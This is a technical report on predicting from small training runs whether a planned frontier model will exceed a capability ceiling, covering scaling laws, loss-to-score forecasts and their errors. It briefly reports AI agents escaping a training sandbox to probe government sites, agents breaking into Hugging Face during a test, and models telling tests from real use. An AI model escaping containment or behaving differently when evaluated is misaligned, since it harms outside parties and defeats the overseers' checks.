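# Predicting before training whether an AI model will exceed a capability ceiling

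## What has to be predicted, and when a training run can be stopped

A capability ceiling is a limit on what an AI model may be able to do. It is set as a score on a named test, under stated conditions, that the model must not exceed. Some developers already list abilities that they would consider intolerable without safeguards. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, gives the example of helping people with basic technical training to create and deploy chemical or biological weapons. In November 2026, OpenAI went further with *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, which argues for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman left open where the first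 limit should sit and who would check that companies respect it.

A model's abilities come out of training rather than being built in one at a time, and the developer learns what they are by testing. A developer who wants to stay under a ceiling therefore has to forecast a model's score before training it. In a passage about its 2023 model GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that a sense of a model's capabilities before training can improve decisions about safety and deployment (quoted in Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*).

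### How a frontier model comes into being

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. It is a network of simple computing units, and each connection between units has an adjustable strength called a weight. For practical purposes the weights are the model, because anyone who has the file of weights and enough computers can run it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of such a model into stages, of which pretraining and post-training matter most for a forecast.

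In pretraining, the developer feeds the network a vast amount of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights slightly so that the token that did come next would have received a higher probability. This process runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips and produces a "base model". In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), regards most other techniques in AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from this fairly simple procedure.

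During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a working but unfinished model that researchers can test like any other. For instance, Schaeffer and colleagues scored 13 checkpoints of Amber, an open model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network, mostly weights).

Post-training is everything that follows pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards success; for mathematics and code, another program can often check the answer. Developers typically alternate between such techniques and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Then they connect the model to tools such as a web browser, and to software that lets it plan and act over many steps. Bengio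 and colleagues report that earlier improvements came largely from bigger pretraining runs, but that since January 2025 they have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. This shift matters for forecasting because the best-understood prediction methods apply to pretraining.

### From compute to a finished score

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Schaeffer and colleagues use the standard approximation for pretraining compute, C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The developer chooses N and D, so it knows the compute before the run starts.

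Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token, averaged over the whole text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one would have a loss of zero. If that probability were always one half, the loss would be about 0.69, using natural logarithms.

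Loss per token depends on the text and on how the developer splits it into tokens. OpenAI measured 13 of its base models on the same held-out data from its own codebase, so those 13 figures are comparable (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Comparing losses between companies is harder. Davidmanheim (2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*) objects that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token without making its models any better.

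A downstream score is a model's result on a test of some ability, for example the share of programming tasks that it completes. Ceilings concern scores of this kind. Getting from the planned compute to the score of the finished model takes three predictions:

1. from training compute to pretraining loss;
2. from pretraining loss to the base model's score on the test;
3. from the base model's score to the score of the finished model, after post-training.

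The step from compute to loss is the best supported. Researchers fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the losses of small models and extend it to the large one. This assumes that the large run follows the same recipe as the small ones, but recipes change. Cotra and Denain found that in OpenAI's data, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Extending the earlier trend by calendar date would have badly underestimated the later fall. A forecast for a particular run therefore needs small models trained in the same way.

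Predicting a model's test score from its loss requires a separate formula. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) used a collection of 104 models to fit laws for the loss, then fitted a second relation between loss and the error rate on tests. The second relation is less reliable. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the score on a multiple-choice question depends on how much probability the model puts on each wrong option as well as on the right one. The loss on the right answer doesn't measure how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong options. Some abilities also seem to appear abruptly as models grow, though researchers dispute how much of this comes from the way they score the tests.

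The step from base model to finished model can be the largest. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability, and it attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning (RL). Even a flawless prediction of the loss would have given about the same answer for both models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the RL stage. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) estimates in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that a measure of pretraining alone misses at least half the picture.

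Each prediction takes the previous one as its input, so an error in the predicted loss causes an error in the predicted score even if the formula relating loss to score is perfect. Post-training then adds another error, and the errors may not cancel.

### Before, during and after the run

A developer can decide to hold back before a training run starts, during it, or after it has finished. By deciding later, the developer has better evidence but fewer options.

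Before training starts, no weights exist and the developer has paid only for small trial runs and preparation, so holding back mostly means losing time. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic decided to put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and said it was mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment (how far its behavior matches what its makers intend). The delay was not based on a forecast of a test score, so it is not evidence that such forecasts work. It does give an idea of how much the lost time matters, since Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

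During the run the developer can test checkpoints, but it is already spending real money. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September 2026, for the second time in three months. An agent, a model that acts by using tools, had got out of the closed-off computing environment in which OpenAI was training it. Here too, the developer stopped because of something a model did, not because of a predicted score. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026) reports that OpenAI will not resume the affected run and will start a new one with more measures to keep the model to its task. When a developer abandons a run, it loses much of the computation, apart from what it can salvage from earlier checkpoints. Constantin quotes Altman and Brockman, who later wrote that the September pause came "at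 a real competitive cost".

After the run, the developer can measure the model's score, but it has already spent the money. Bengio and colleagues estimate that acquiring what is needed to develop a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The weights now exist as a file that a thief could copy. The developer can also use the model inside the company without releasing it, and the most consequential use may be building the next model. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic has adopted a rule for this situation, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. A developer that finds its model over the ceiling can still lock the weights away or delthem. It would then have paid for the whole run and got nothing it could use, which gives it a strong reason to look for another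 interpretation of the result.

Testing a model can itself do harm. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign over OpenAI's obligations to its nonprofit parent, describes a test the company ran on an unreleased model of unknown capability in the summer of 2026. During the test, the agents regained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, taking more than 17,000 separate actions in one weekend. Bengio and colleagues warn that even tests of a finished model can miss a dangerous ability, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

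### Two ways of being wrong

A missed crossing happens when the developer predicts a score below the ceiling but trains a model that scores above it. A false alarm happens when the developer predicts a crossing and cancels, shrinks or delays a run whose model would have stayed below the ceiling.

A false alarm mostly harms the developer, through idle time and lost ground to competitors, although customers also go without a model that would have been acceptable. A missed crossing can harm people who had no part in the decision. Hugging Face is a fair example, although OpenAI was not working to a published ceiling at the time. A developer that makes its own forecasts therefore has a reason to favor those that let the run continue, since it bears most of the harm from excessive caution but only part of the harm from too little. According to Constantin, OpenAI argues for shared rules on similar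 grounds, saying that cautious companies fall behind without them. Governments face a related problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

Proper testing of the finished model will reveal a missed crossing, but a false alarm that leads to a cancelled run usually goes undetected, because nobody finds out what the model would have scored. A developer's record of past forecasts tends to contain the runs it allowed to finish, so it is hard to tell from the record alone whether the developer has been too cautious.

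### What a usable forecast contains

A forecast that helps someone decide whether to stop a training run names a test and a threshold score. "The next model will be stronger" gives no such help, and almost no result could refute it. A usable forecast also fixes the test conditions, including the number of attempts, the tools and the computation allowed per task, because the same weights can score very differently when any of these changes. It gives a probability, which outsiders can check only over many forecasts. One outcome cannot show that a probability of 10% was wrong, but events given 10% should happen about one time in ten. Forecasters register the prediction before the result is known, so that nobody can adjust it afterwards.

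Public statements by the leading companies fall well short of this. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. But he adds, in a passage Davidmanheim quotes, that he does not know what the capabilities will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. He specifies no test, threshold or probability, though he was arguing for a common measure of progress and did not offer the sentence as a forecast of any particular score. He also acknowledges the gap. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists detachment from actionable evaluations among the difficulties he names. When OpenAI published its losses, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a comment Mowshowitz reproduces, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

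An invented example shows the alternative. Suppose that a developer plans a training run of 10^26 operations and has accepted a ceiling of 50% on a test of hard tasks. The run is large, though not outlandish. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) cites the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations, in many cases far less. The day before pretraining begins, the developer registers a statement of this form:

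> After all post-training, the model will complete more than 50% of the tasks on the test, with one attempt at each task, the agreed tools and a fixed compute budget per attempt. Probability: ___%.

The developer and whoever enforces the ceiling can agree on every part of the statement except the probability, which has to be based on evidence. On that day, the only evidence comes from existing models, most of them much smaller than the planned one.

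## Predicting the loss of a large run from small ones

Scaling laws work because pretraining loss falls along a smooth curve as a model gets bigger and trains on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, popularized the usual formula for the curve after training more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

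N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Researchers estimate the five constants from finished runs. E is the loss that would remain even for an unlimited model trained on unlimited text, because most sentences could continue in several ways and no model can always predict which one the writer chose. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. With α at about 0.35, doubling the parameters removes about a fifth of the size term and does not change the data term.

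A developer with a fixed budget has to trade size against data, since compute is roughly 6ND. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, set out the algebra. Replacing D with C/6N leaves N as the only free choice. The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero, and the model size at that point grows as C^(β/(α+β)). With that size back in the formula, both terms shrink by the same power of compute:

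loss − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

Pearce and Song use two sets of constants. One is from Hoffmann's paper and the other from *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a re-analysis of the same experiments by the research group Epoch AI, which partly reconstructed the data and refitted the curve. With Epoch's constants the exponent is about 0.178, so ten times the compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor. Applied to the invented run of 10^26 operations, the two sets give these results:

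| | Hoffmann and colleagues | *Chinchilla Scaling* |
|---|---|---|
| E (floor) | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A and α (size) | 406.4 and 0.3392 | 482.0 and 0.3478 |
| B and β (data) | 410.7 and 0.2849 | 2085.43 and 0.3658 |
| Best model size | 0.42 trillion parameters | 1.0 trillion parameters |
| Best amount of text | 39 trillion tokens | 16 trillion tokens |
| Loss above the floor | 0.101 | 0.063 |
| Predicted loss | 1.794 | 1.880 |

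These predictions are illustrations, since a real developer would fit constants to its own models. They differ by 0.086 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural), which is more than the entire loss above the floor in Epoch's version. Most of the difficulty comes from the floor, which researchers don't observe directly and have to infer from how the curve bends.

Leaving the floor out is worse. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) used the five smallest models in the public Pythia family to predict the three largest. Without a floor, the curve predicted a loss for the 12-billion-parameter model that was 0.50 nats too low. Adding a floor cut the average error on held-out passages from 22% to 6%. Predicting too low a loss makes the target run look stronger than it will be, so a developer under a ceiling would get a false alarm.

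### From small runs to a forecast

In outline, the developer does the following:

1. It fixes the recipe: the network's architecture, the mixture of text, the way of splitting text into tokens, the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), and rules for changing the settings with size.
2. It trains a model ladder by that recipe, with rungs spread over several factors of ten in compute.
3. At each rung it tries many values of the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of each weight adjustment, and keeps the best run.
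4. It measures the loss of every rung on the same held-out text.
5. It searches for the constants that bring the formula closest to the measured losses.
6. It puts the target run's N and D into the formula and states an interval around the answer.

The standard method for the fit in step 5 starts from 4,500 guesses at the five constants, improves each guess in small steps, and keeps the one that ends up closest to the data. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four ladders from the literature, looked for other constants that matched the small runs at least as well as the standard answer, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest run. The predicted compute needed to reach a given loss varied between curves by a factor of 14 on the most consistent ladder and 146 on the least.

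Some of that comes from poor searching, since the standard method missed the best available fit by 2% to 180%. But better searching doesn't remove the problem. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves within 1% of the best possible fit that disagreed by a factor of about 75. They propose an algorithm that finds the highest and lowest loss predicted by any near-best fit. This range seems a sensible minimum for the interval in step 6. The interval needs to be wider than that because the range assumes the equation has the right form.

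The choice of formula matters most when the runs are badly placed. *Skaling* (2026) replaced Hoffmann's formula with one in which size and data interact. The change hardly affected the error in the furthest predictions when the formula was fitted to a full grid of runs, but it cut that error to about a sixth when the formula was fitted to an L-shaped selection from the same collection.

### Forecasts made in advance

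The best-known success is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's final loss, described in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The loss was measured on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted a power law in compute, with a floor, to the losses of smaller models trained by the same method. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began and used no partial results from the run.

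The GPT-4 Technical Report says the small runs used "at most 10,000x less compute" than GPT-4. The phrase is ambiguous, but it probably means that even the largest small run used about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, since the abstract says "no more than 1/1,000th" for the forecasts as a group. The report calls the result highly accurate and shows it on a graph, but gives no figure for the error. It also does not disclose the model's size, data or compute, so nobody outside the company can redo the fit.

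Marin is an open project that publishes its models and methods, so outsiders can check its forecasts. For a set of models called Delphi, the team fitted a law to runs of up to 3×10^20 operations and used it to forecast the loss of larger runs, ending with one of 10^23. According to Marin's model card, reproduced in FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the forecast for that last run was off by 0.2%. *Meta Models* (2026) later compared several methods on seven of the larger runs. Marin's forecast was off by 0.018 nats on average, while Hoffmann's formula, fitted in the plain way to 81 of the small runs, was off by 0.149. The paper's own method was off by only 0.009 on average, but its error grew from 0.005 at 10^21 operations to 0.032 at 10^23.

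Marin also registered a forecast for a mixture-of-experts model, a different design in which only part of the network processes each token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the team predicted a loss of 2.252 and the actual loss was lower. When a forecast is used to enforce a capability ceiling, an error in this direction can mean failing to flag a model that will exceed it.

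An average error of 0.018 nats is probably negligible for planning a budget, but the curve is so flat at large scale that the same error can correspond to a large difference in compute. With Epoch's constants, if the invented run finished 0.018 nats below its predicted loss, it would match the loss the curve predicts for nearly seven times the compute. The Marin runs also stop at a thousandth of the invented run's size, so they provide little evidence about how the error behaves at that scale.

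### Two laws that disagreed

In 2020 Jared Kaplan's team concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute. Hoffmann's team put the exponent at 0.50. With ten times the compute, a developer following Kaplan's law would train a model about 5.4 times larger on 1.9 times the text, while one following Hoffmann's would increase both about 3.2 times. Hoffmann's team tested their law by training the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla with the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but four times the data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. Developers who had followed Kaplan's law had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on.

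The laws also gave different curves for loss. Kaplan's curve fell as C^−0.057 and had no floor. Hoffmann's had a floor, and the loss above it fell with an exponent roughly three times as large.

Pearce and Song trace most of the gap to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team left out the embedding layers, which turn tokens into numbers the network can process. These layers hold a small share of a large model's parameters, but half of the total in a model with about 20 million. Kaplan's models ranged from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion. Pearce and Song used Hoffmann's formula to generate artificial training curves for models of those sizes, counted parameters as Kaplan's team had, and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78.

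Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, used real training runs, more than 900 of them, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They reproduced Kaplan's setup and then corrected it one step at a time, on two collections of text:

| Setup | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup | 0.864 | 0.835 |
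| Count the last layer's compute | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The learning rate is the size of each weight adjustment. Developers usually raise it from near zero during a warm-up phase and lower it again towards the end. Kaplan's warm-up was so long that the smallest models needed extra text to complete it. Hoffmann's team had suspected the lowering of the rate at the end, but it explains little.

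In these experiments, counting accounts for less than half of the gap, so Pearce and Song probably give it too much weight. Their result differs partly because they set out to explain the figure of 0.73, which Kaplan's team got by correcting its first measurement, 0.88, for batch size (the amount of text processed between adjustments).

The fitted line matched the data almost perfectly in every row of the table, including the one with all of Kaplan's choices. R² was at least 0.993, where 1 is a perfect match. A developer therefore can't find this kind of mistake by checking how well the curve fits its ladder of small models. Porian and colleagues also found that shortening the warm-up and tuning the optimizer lowered the loss a lot at small scales and only slightly at larger ones. If a developer skips that work, its small models will have a higher loss than they should, and the curve through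 them will tend to fall too steeply.

Outsiders often can't check a published scaling law. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws, of which 45 gave a fitted law. Only 28 described how they fitted their curves, 19 came with analysis code, and 17 supplied the measured scores or the checkpoints. Most of the papers that reported the number of data points used fewer than 50 per law. Li and colleagues found no agreement on how far beyond its data a law stays accurate.

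Even Hoffmann's paper had problems of this sort. *Chinchilla Scaling* found that Hoffmann's published constants did not fit the paper's own data, and that error bars as narrow as Hoffmann's would have required more than 600,000 training runs. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) still supports Hoffmann's advice to grow model size and data together. But that advice can be right even if the predicted loss is wrong, and forecasting whether a model will exceed a capability ceiling depends on the predicted loss.

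### How much tuning the small models need

Li and colleagues found that scaling laws based on models under about 100 million parameters were unreliable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that models this small are suitable for fitting laws, but that researchers have not tuned them enough. They fitted laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters, checked the method on models of 67 million and 134 million, and reserved the 268 million size for the final test.

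At each size, they drew combinations of hyperparameters at random and kept the best result. With 4 combinations per size, no law was visible. With 16, the results were too noisy to estimate one. With 64, a law showed clearly but predicted larger models poorly, and it became accurate only with 256.

Good settings are rarer in small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, against 28.1% at 134 million. Someone who tries four random combinations at the smallest size has only about a 28% chance of finding one that good. If all four miss, the loss measured at that size is too high, by an amount that depends on luck.

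Other choices mattered less than earlier work suggests. Lourie and colleagues counted parameters in six ways and got a reasonable law each time. The exception was lowering the learning rate towards the end of training, which cut the squared error on the test models by 98%. Porian and colleagues found that this decay barely affects which model size is best, but the two findings are compatible because decay still affects the loss each model reaches, which is what a forecaster wants to know.

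Small models can be tuned thoroughly because each run takes little compute. When model size and data grow in proportion, compute rises with the square of model size, so one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million.

Long extrapolations are still risky, however. Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit on independent samples, each with 128 runs at each of four sizes. The curves agreed near the data but spread apart beyond it, mainly because the estimated floor differed between samples. The floor also mattered when they compared two placements of the normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a workable range. With the same runs, the fitted curves had the older placement eventually overtaking the newer one if each had its own floor, but the newer one staying ahead if both shared a floor.

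Their successful test covered an eightfold jump in model size. A developer planning a run of 10^26 operations has to extrapolate much further from runs like these, and estimates of the loss floor become reliable only once the curve starts to level off. The developer probably needs a few large, expensive runs as well as many cheap ones, even though each large run uses money and time that the forecast was supposed to save.

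### Why last year's curve misses this year's model

All five constants are specific to one training recipe. A different mixture of text changes the floor, because some text is easier to predict. A better optimizer or architecture can lower the whole curve or make it steeper. How long the developer trains a model of a given size matters too. Marin Community's model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* warns that the recipe aims for the lowest loss for a given training budget, and that a smaller model trained for longer may be preferable for heavy use. A company that trains a smaller model for longer cannot predict its loss from compute alone, and has to use the version with N and D.

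Improvements in method are large enough to matter within a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. They used results from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. To isolate the effect of compute, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because each generation was trained by one recipe. Capability rose by 0.168 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Among the leading models, capability beyond what their compute explained rose by 0.297 points a year, which is the gain expected from multiplying compute by exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

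The estimated yearly gain ranges from nothing to fiftyfold, depending on which Llama generation is used for the first number. Bengio and colleagues cite an earlier study that put it at two to six times.

If the sixfold estimate is right, a run of 10^26 operations with this year's recipe is equivalent to one of about 6×10^26 with last year's. With Epoch's constants, the predicted loss would be 1.863 instead of 1.880. This conversion is rough because Ho and colleagues measured capability rather than loss. Still, a developer that reuses an old curve will expect a weaker model than it gets, and may fail to predict that the model will exceed the ceiling.

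A fixed yearly correction may not make the old curve accurate. Ho and colleagues assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, and say they lack the data to test this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some of the largest gains grew with scale, which means small trial runs would understate them. It estimates that the change from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, the type behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 352 at 2023 compute budgets. Innovations that helped equally at all scales added only a factor of 2.6.

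The developer in the example therefore has to freeze its recipe when it registers the forecast. If its engineers find an improvement later, they can retrain enough of the ladder to see whether the slope has changed, or leave the improvement for the next model.

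## Turning a predicted loss into a predicted test score

The usual method predicts a test score from training compute in two steps. It first uses compute to predict the task loss, which is the loss measured only on the correct answers to the test's questions, and then uses the task loss to predict the score.

### The two-step method

To measure task loss on a multiple-choice test, a researcher gives the model each question followed by the right answer and records how much probability the model assigns to the answer's text. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) divides the loss by the answer's length in bytes, so that the result depends less on how the text is split into tokens.

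In the first step, the forecaster fits a power law to the task losses of the model ladder and extends it to the target run. Bhagia's team uses Hoffmann's formula, with one term for model size and one for data. In the second step, the forecaster plots each small model's score against its task loss L and fits an S-shaped curve:

score = b + a/(1 + exp(k(L − L₀)))

The constant b is roughly the score from guessing, and a is the gap between that and the highest possible score. L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between the two, and k sets how steeply the score rises as loss falls. The curve has this shape because a weak model can only guess, a strong one gets nearly everything right, and the score rises quickly somewhere in between. For MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects with four options per question, the fitted b was 26% and the fitted a was 74%.

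Meta used this method for its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company trained small models using between 6×10^18 and 10^22 operations and fitted a straight line to their task losses on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. It fitted the S-curve to these models and the older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute. Training the large model took 3.8×10^25 operations, about 3,800 times as many as the largest of the small models, and the forecast was slightly below its real score.

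That is a long way to extrapolate successfully, but Meta shows the result for only one test, in a graph, and doesn't state the size of the error. The Llama 2 models also made the second step easier because they filled in a part of the S-curve that the small models could not reach. The prediction was slightly too low, and an error in that direction can cause a forecast to miss that a model will cross the ceiling.

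### The invented run

Suppose that the developer planning a run of 10^26 operations has fitted both steps to its ladder and obtained these formulas, where C is training compute:

task loss = 1.40 + 0.80 × (C/10^21)^−0.10

score = 1/(1 + exp(20 × (task loss − 1.68)))

| Training compute | Task loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 2.035 | 0.1% |
| 10^23 | 1.905 | 1% |
| 10^24 | 1.801 | 8% |
| 10^25 | 1.718 | 32% |
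| 10^26 | 1.653 | 63% |

The predicted score is above the 50% ceiling. The curve crosses the ceiling at a task loss of 1.68, which corresponds to a training run of about 3.6×10^25 operations, about a third of the planned size.

The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the predicted loss, because the score doubles between the last two rows while the loss falls by only 0.065. If the final loss is 0.04 higher than predicted, the score is 44% instead of 63% and the model stays under the ceiling. If it is 0.04 lower, the score is 79%. A final loss 0.027 higher than predicted, an error of 1.6%, is enough to keep the model under the ceiling.

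The same uncertainty looks even larger when measured in training compute. Shifting the whole loss curve by up to 0.04 in either direction puts the crossing point anywhere from about 10^25 to 1.7×10^26 operations. If the developer assumes that errors in the loss follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.04, the probability of exceeding the ceiling is about 75%. These estimates are for the base model, before post-training raises its score.

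### How far off two-step forecasts have been

Bhagia and colleagues report their prediction errors separately for each test. They trained a ladder of 16 models, using four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and training each size on four amounts of text, from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. The targets were two open OLMo 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, which took about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest run on the ladder. The whole ladder used less than 1% of the compute of the two targets combined.

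| Test | Questions | Error in task loss, 13B | Error in score, 7B (points) | Error in score, 13B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.2% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 2.7% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 3.6% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 18.5% | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 0.9% | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 16.0% | 8.0 | 10.0 |
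| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 9.4% | 10.4 | 11.1 |
| Average | | 6.6% | 3.8 | 4.2 |

An average error of about 4 points would be acceptable for a model well below its ceiling. On the two ARC tests, the formula predicted too high a loss, so the real models scored 8 to 11 points better than forecast. This is more worrying, because a developer relying on the forecast could have failed to foresee that a model would exceed its ceiling.

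A bad loss forecast doesn't always produce a bad score forecast. CommonsenseQA had the largest error in predicted loss, but its S-curve is shallow, and the predicted score was off by less than 4 points. On OpenBookQA, the predicted score was wrong even though the predicted loss was nearly right. That test has only 500 questions, so chance alone can move a score by a couple of points.

In the invented example, a 1.6% error in the loss reversed the forecast. The team predicted the 13-billion-parameter model's loss to within 1.6% on only three of the eight tests. This comparison is somewhat harsh because the invented S-curve is steeper than any of the eight real ones, but the test used in a real ceiling could also have a steep curve.

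Forecasts are much more accurate with a larger ladder. With the full ladder, which used 3.2% of the 7-billion-parameter model's compute, the MMLU forecast was off by 1.3% of the score. With a ladder cut down to 0.1%, it was off by about 12%. For a given budget, adding a larger model to the ladder helped more than training the small ones for longer. The same ladder was also used to forecast the scores of a 32-billion-parameter model, which took nearly 600 times the compute of the largest small run. Those forecasts were within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa but were less accurate overall.

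Noise in the task loss can help identify in advance which forecasts to distrust. Bhagia's team measured how much the loss fluctuated over the last ten checkpoints of the largest small model. Across ten tests, this noise had a correlation of 0.82 with the error in the second step. Low noise doesn't guarantee a good forecast, though. The loss on ARC-Challenge was less noisy than average, but the final forecast for that test was the worst of all.

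The results probably overstate the method's accuracy a little. The team left BoolQ and WinoGrande out of the main eight benchmarks because they were noisy, and it compared several versions of the method on the same target models. It also scored the models by which answer text they gave the highest probability. In most published results, a model has to pick a lettered option instead, and small models do no better than chance. To forecast lettered-option scores, the team had to fit the S-curve to checkpoints from the target runs, using up to a quarter of one run and half of the other.

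### Going straight from compute to score

Since each step adds an error, a forecaster might do better with only one. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, propose a law that leaves out the loss:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the share of correct answers, rescaled so that random guessing scores zero. The forecaster fits only two constants, A and α. As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and Q approaches 100%. Plotted against compute on a logarithmic axis, Q again follows an S-shaped curve.

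The Apple team ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, keeping the ratio of tokens to parameters at 20. It fitted the law to runs of up to 6×10^21 operations and used it to predict runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error over twelve tests was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

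The twelve tests included two programming tests, on which the errors were 1.7 and 1.5 points. These results are useful because tests for capability ceilings, like programming tests, often have tasks with many correct solutions, so it isn't obvious which text a forecaster should use to measure a task loss. A version of the law that includes the number of attempts at each programming task had an average error of 2.8 points.

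Krajewski's team compared the methods on its own models and found the one-step law clearly better. The law's average error was 1.5 points, against 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method. The two-step curves often fit the small runs more closely but still predicted the large ones less well. The team attributes this to compounding, in which the second formula magnifies the first one's error.

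Bhagia and colleagues, by contrast, got worse predictions on four of the eight tests when they merged their two formulas into one, and on CommonsenseQA the fitted curve did not depend on model size. This is probably because their merged formula had seven constants and only 16 finished runs to fit them to, whereas Krajewski's has two constants. The simple law also had an easier test, because it was extrapolated over a 6.7-fold jump in compute rather than 80-fold or 200-fold. It may be the better choice over short distances, but no published comparison settles which method is better over long ones.

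In the invented example, the one-step law can go wrong when the developer fits it to small runs. Fitted to the scores at 10^24 and 10^25 operations, it predicts 59% at 10^26, close to the two-step figure of 63%. But if the developer uses the scores at 10^22 and 10^23, it predicts 32%, well under the ceiling. Krajewski's team avoids this problem by dropping runs that score less than 5 points above guessing. In the example, that rule excludes every run below about 5×10^23 operations, so the developer would need several runs that each use at least half a percent of the target run's compute.

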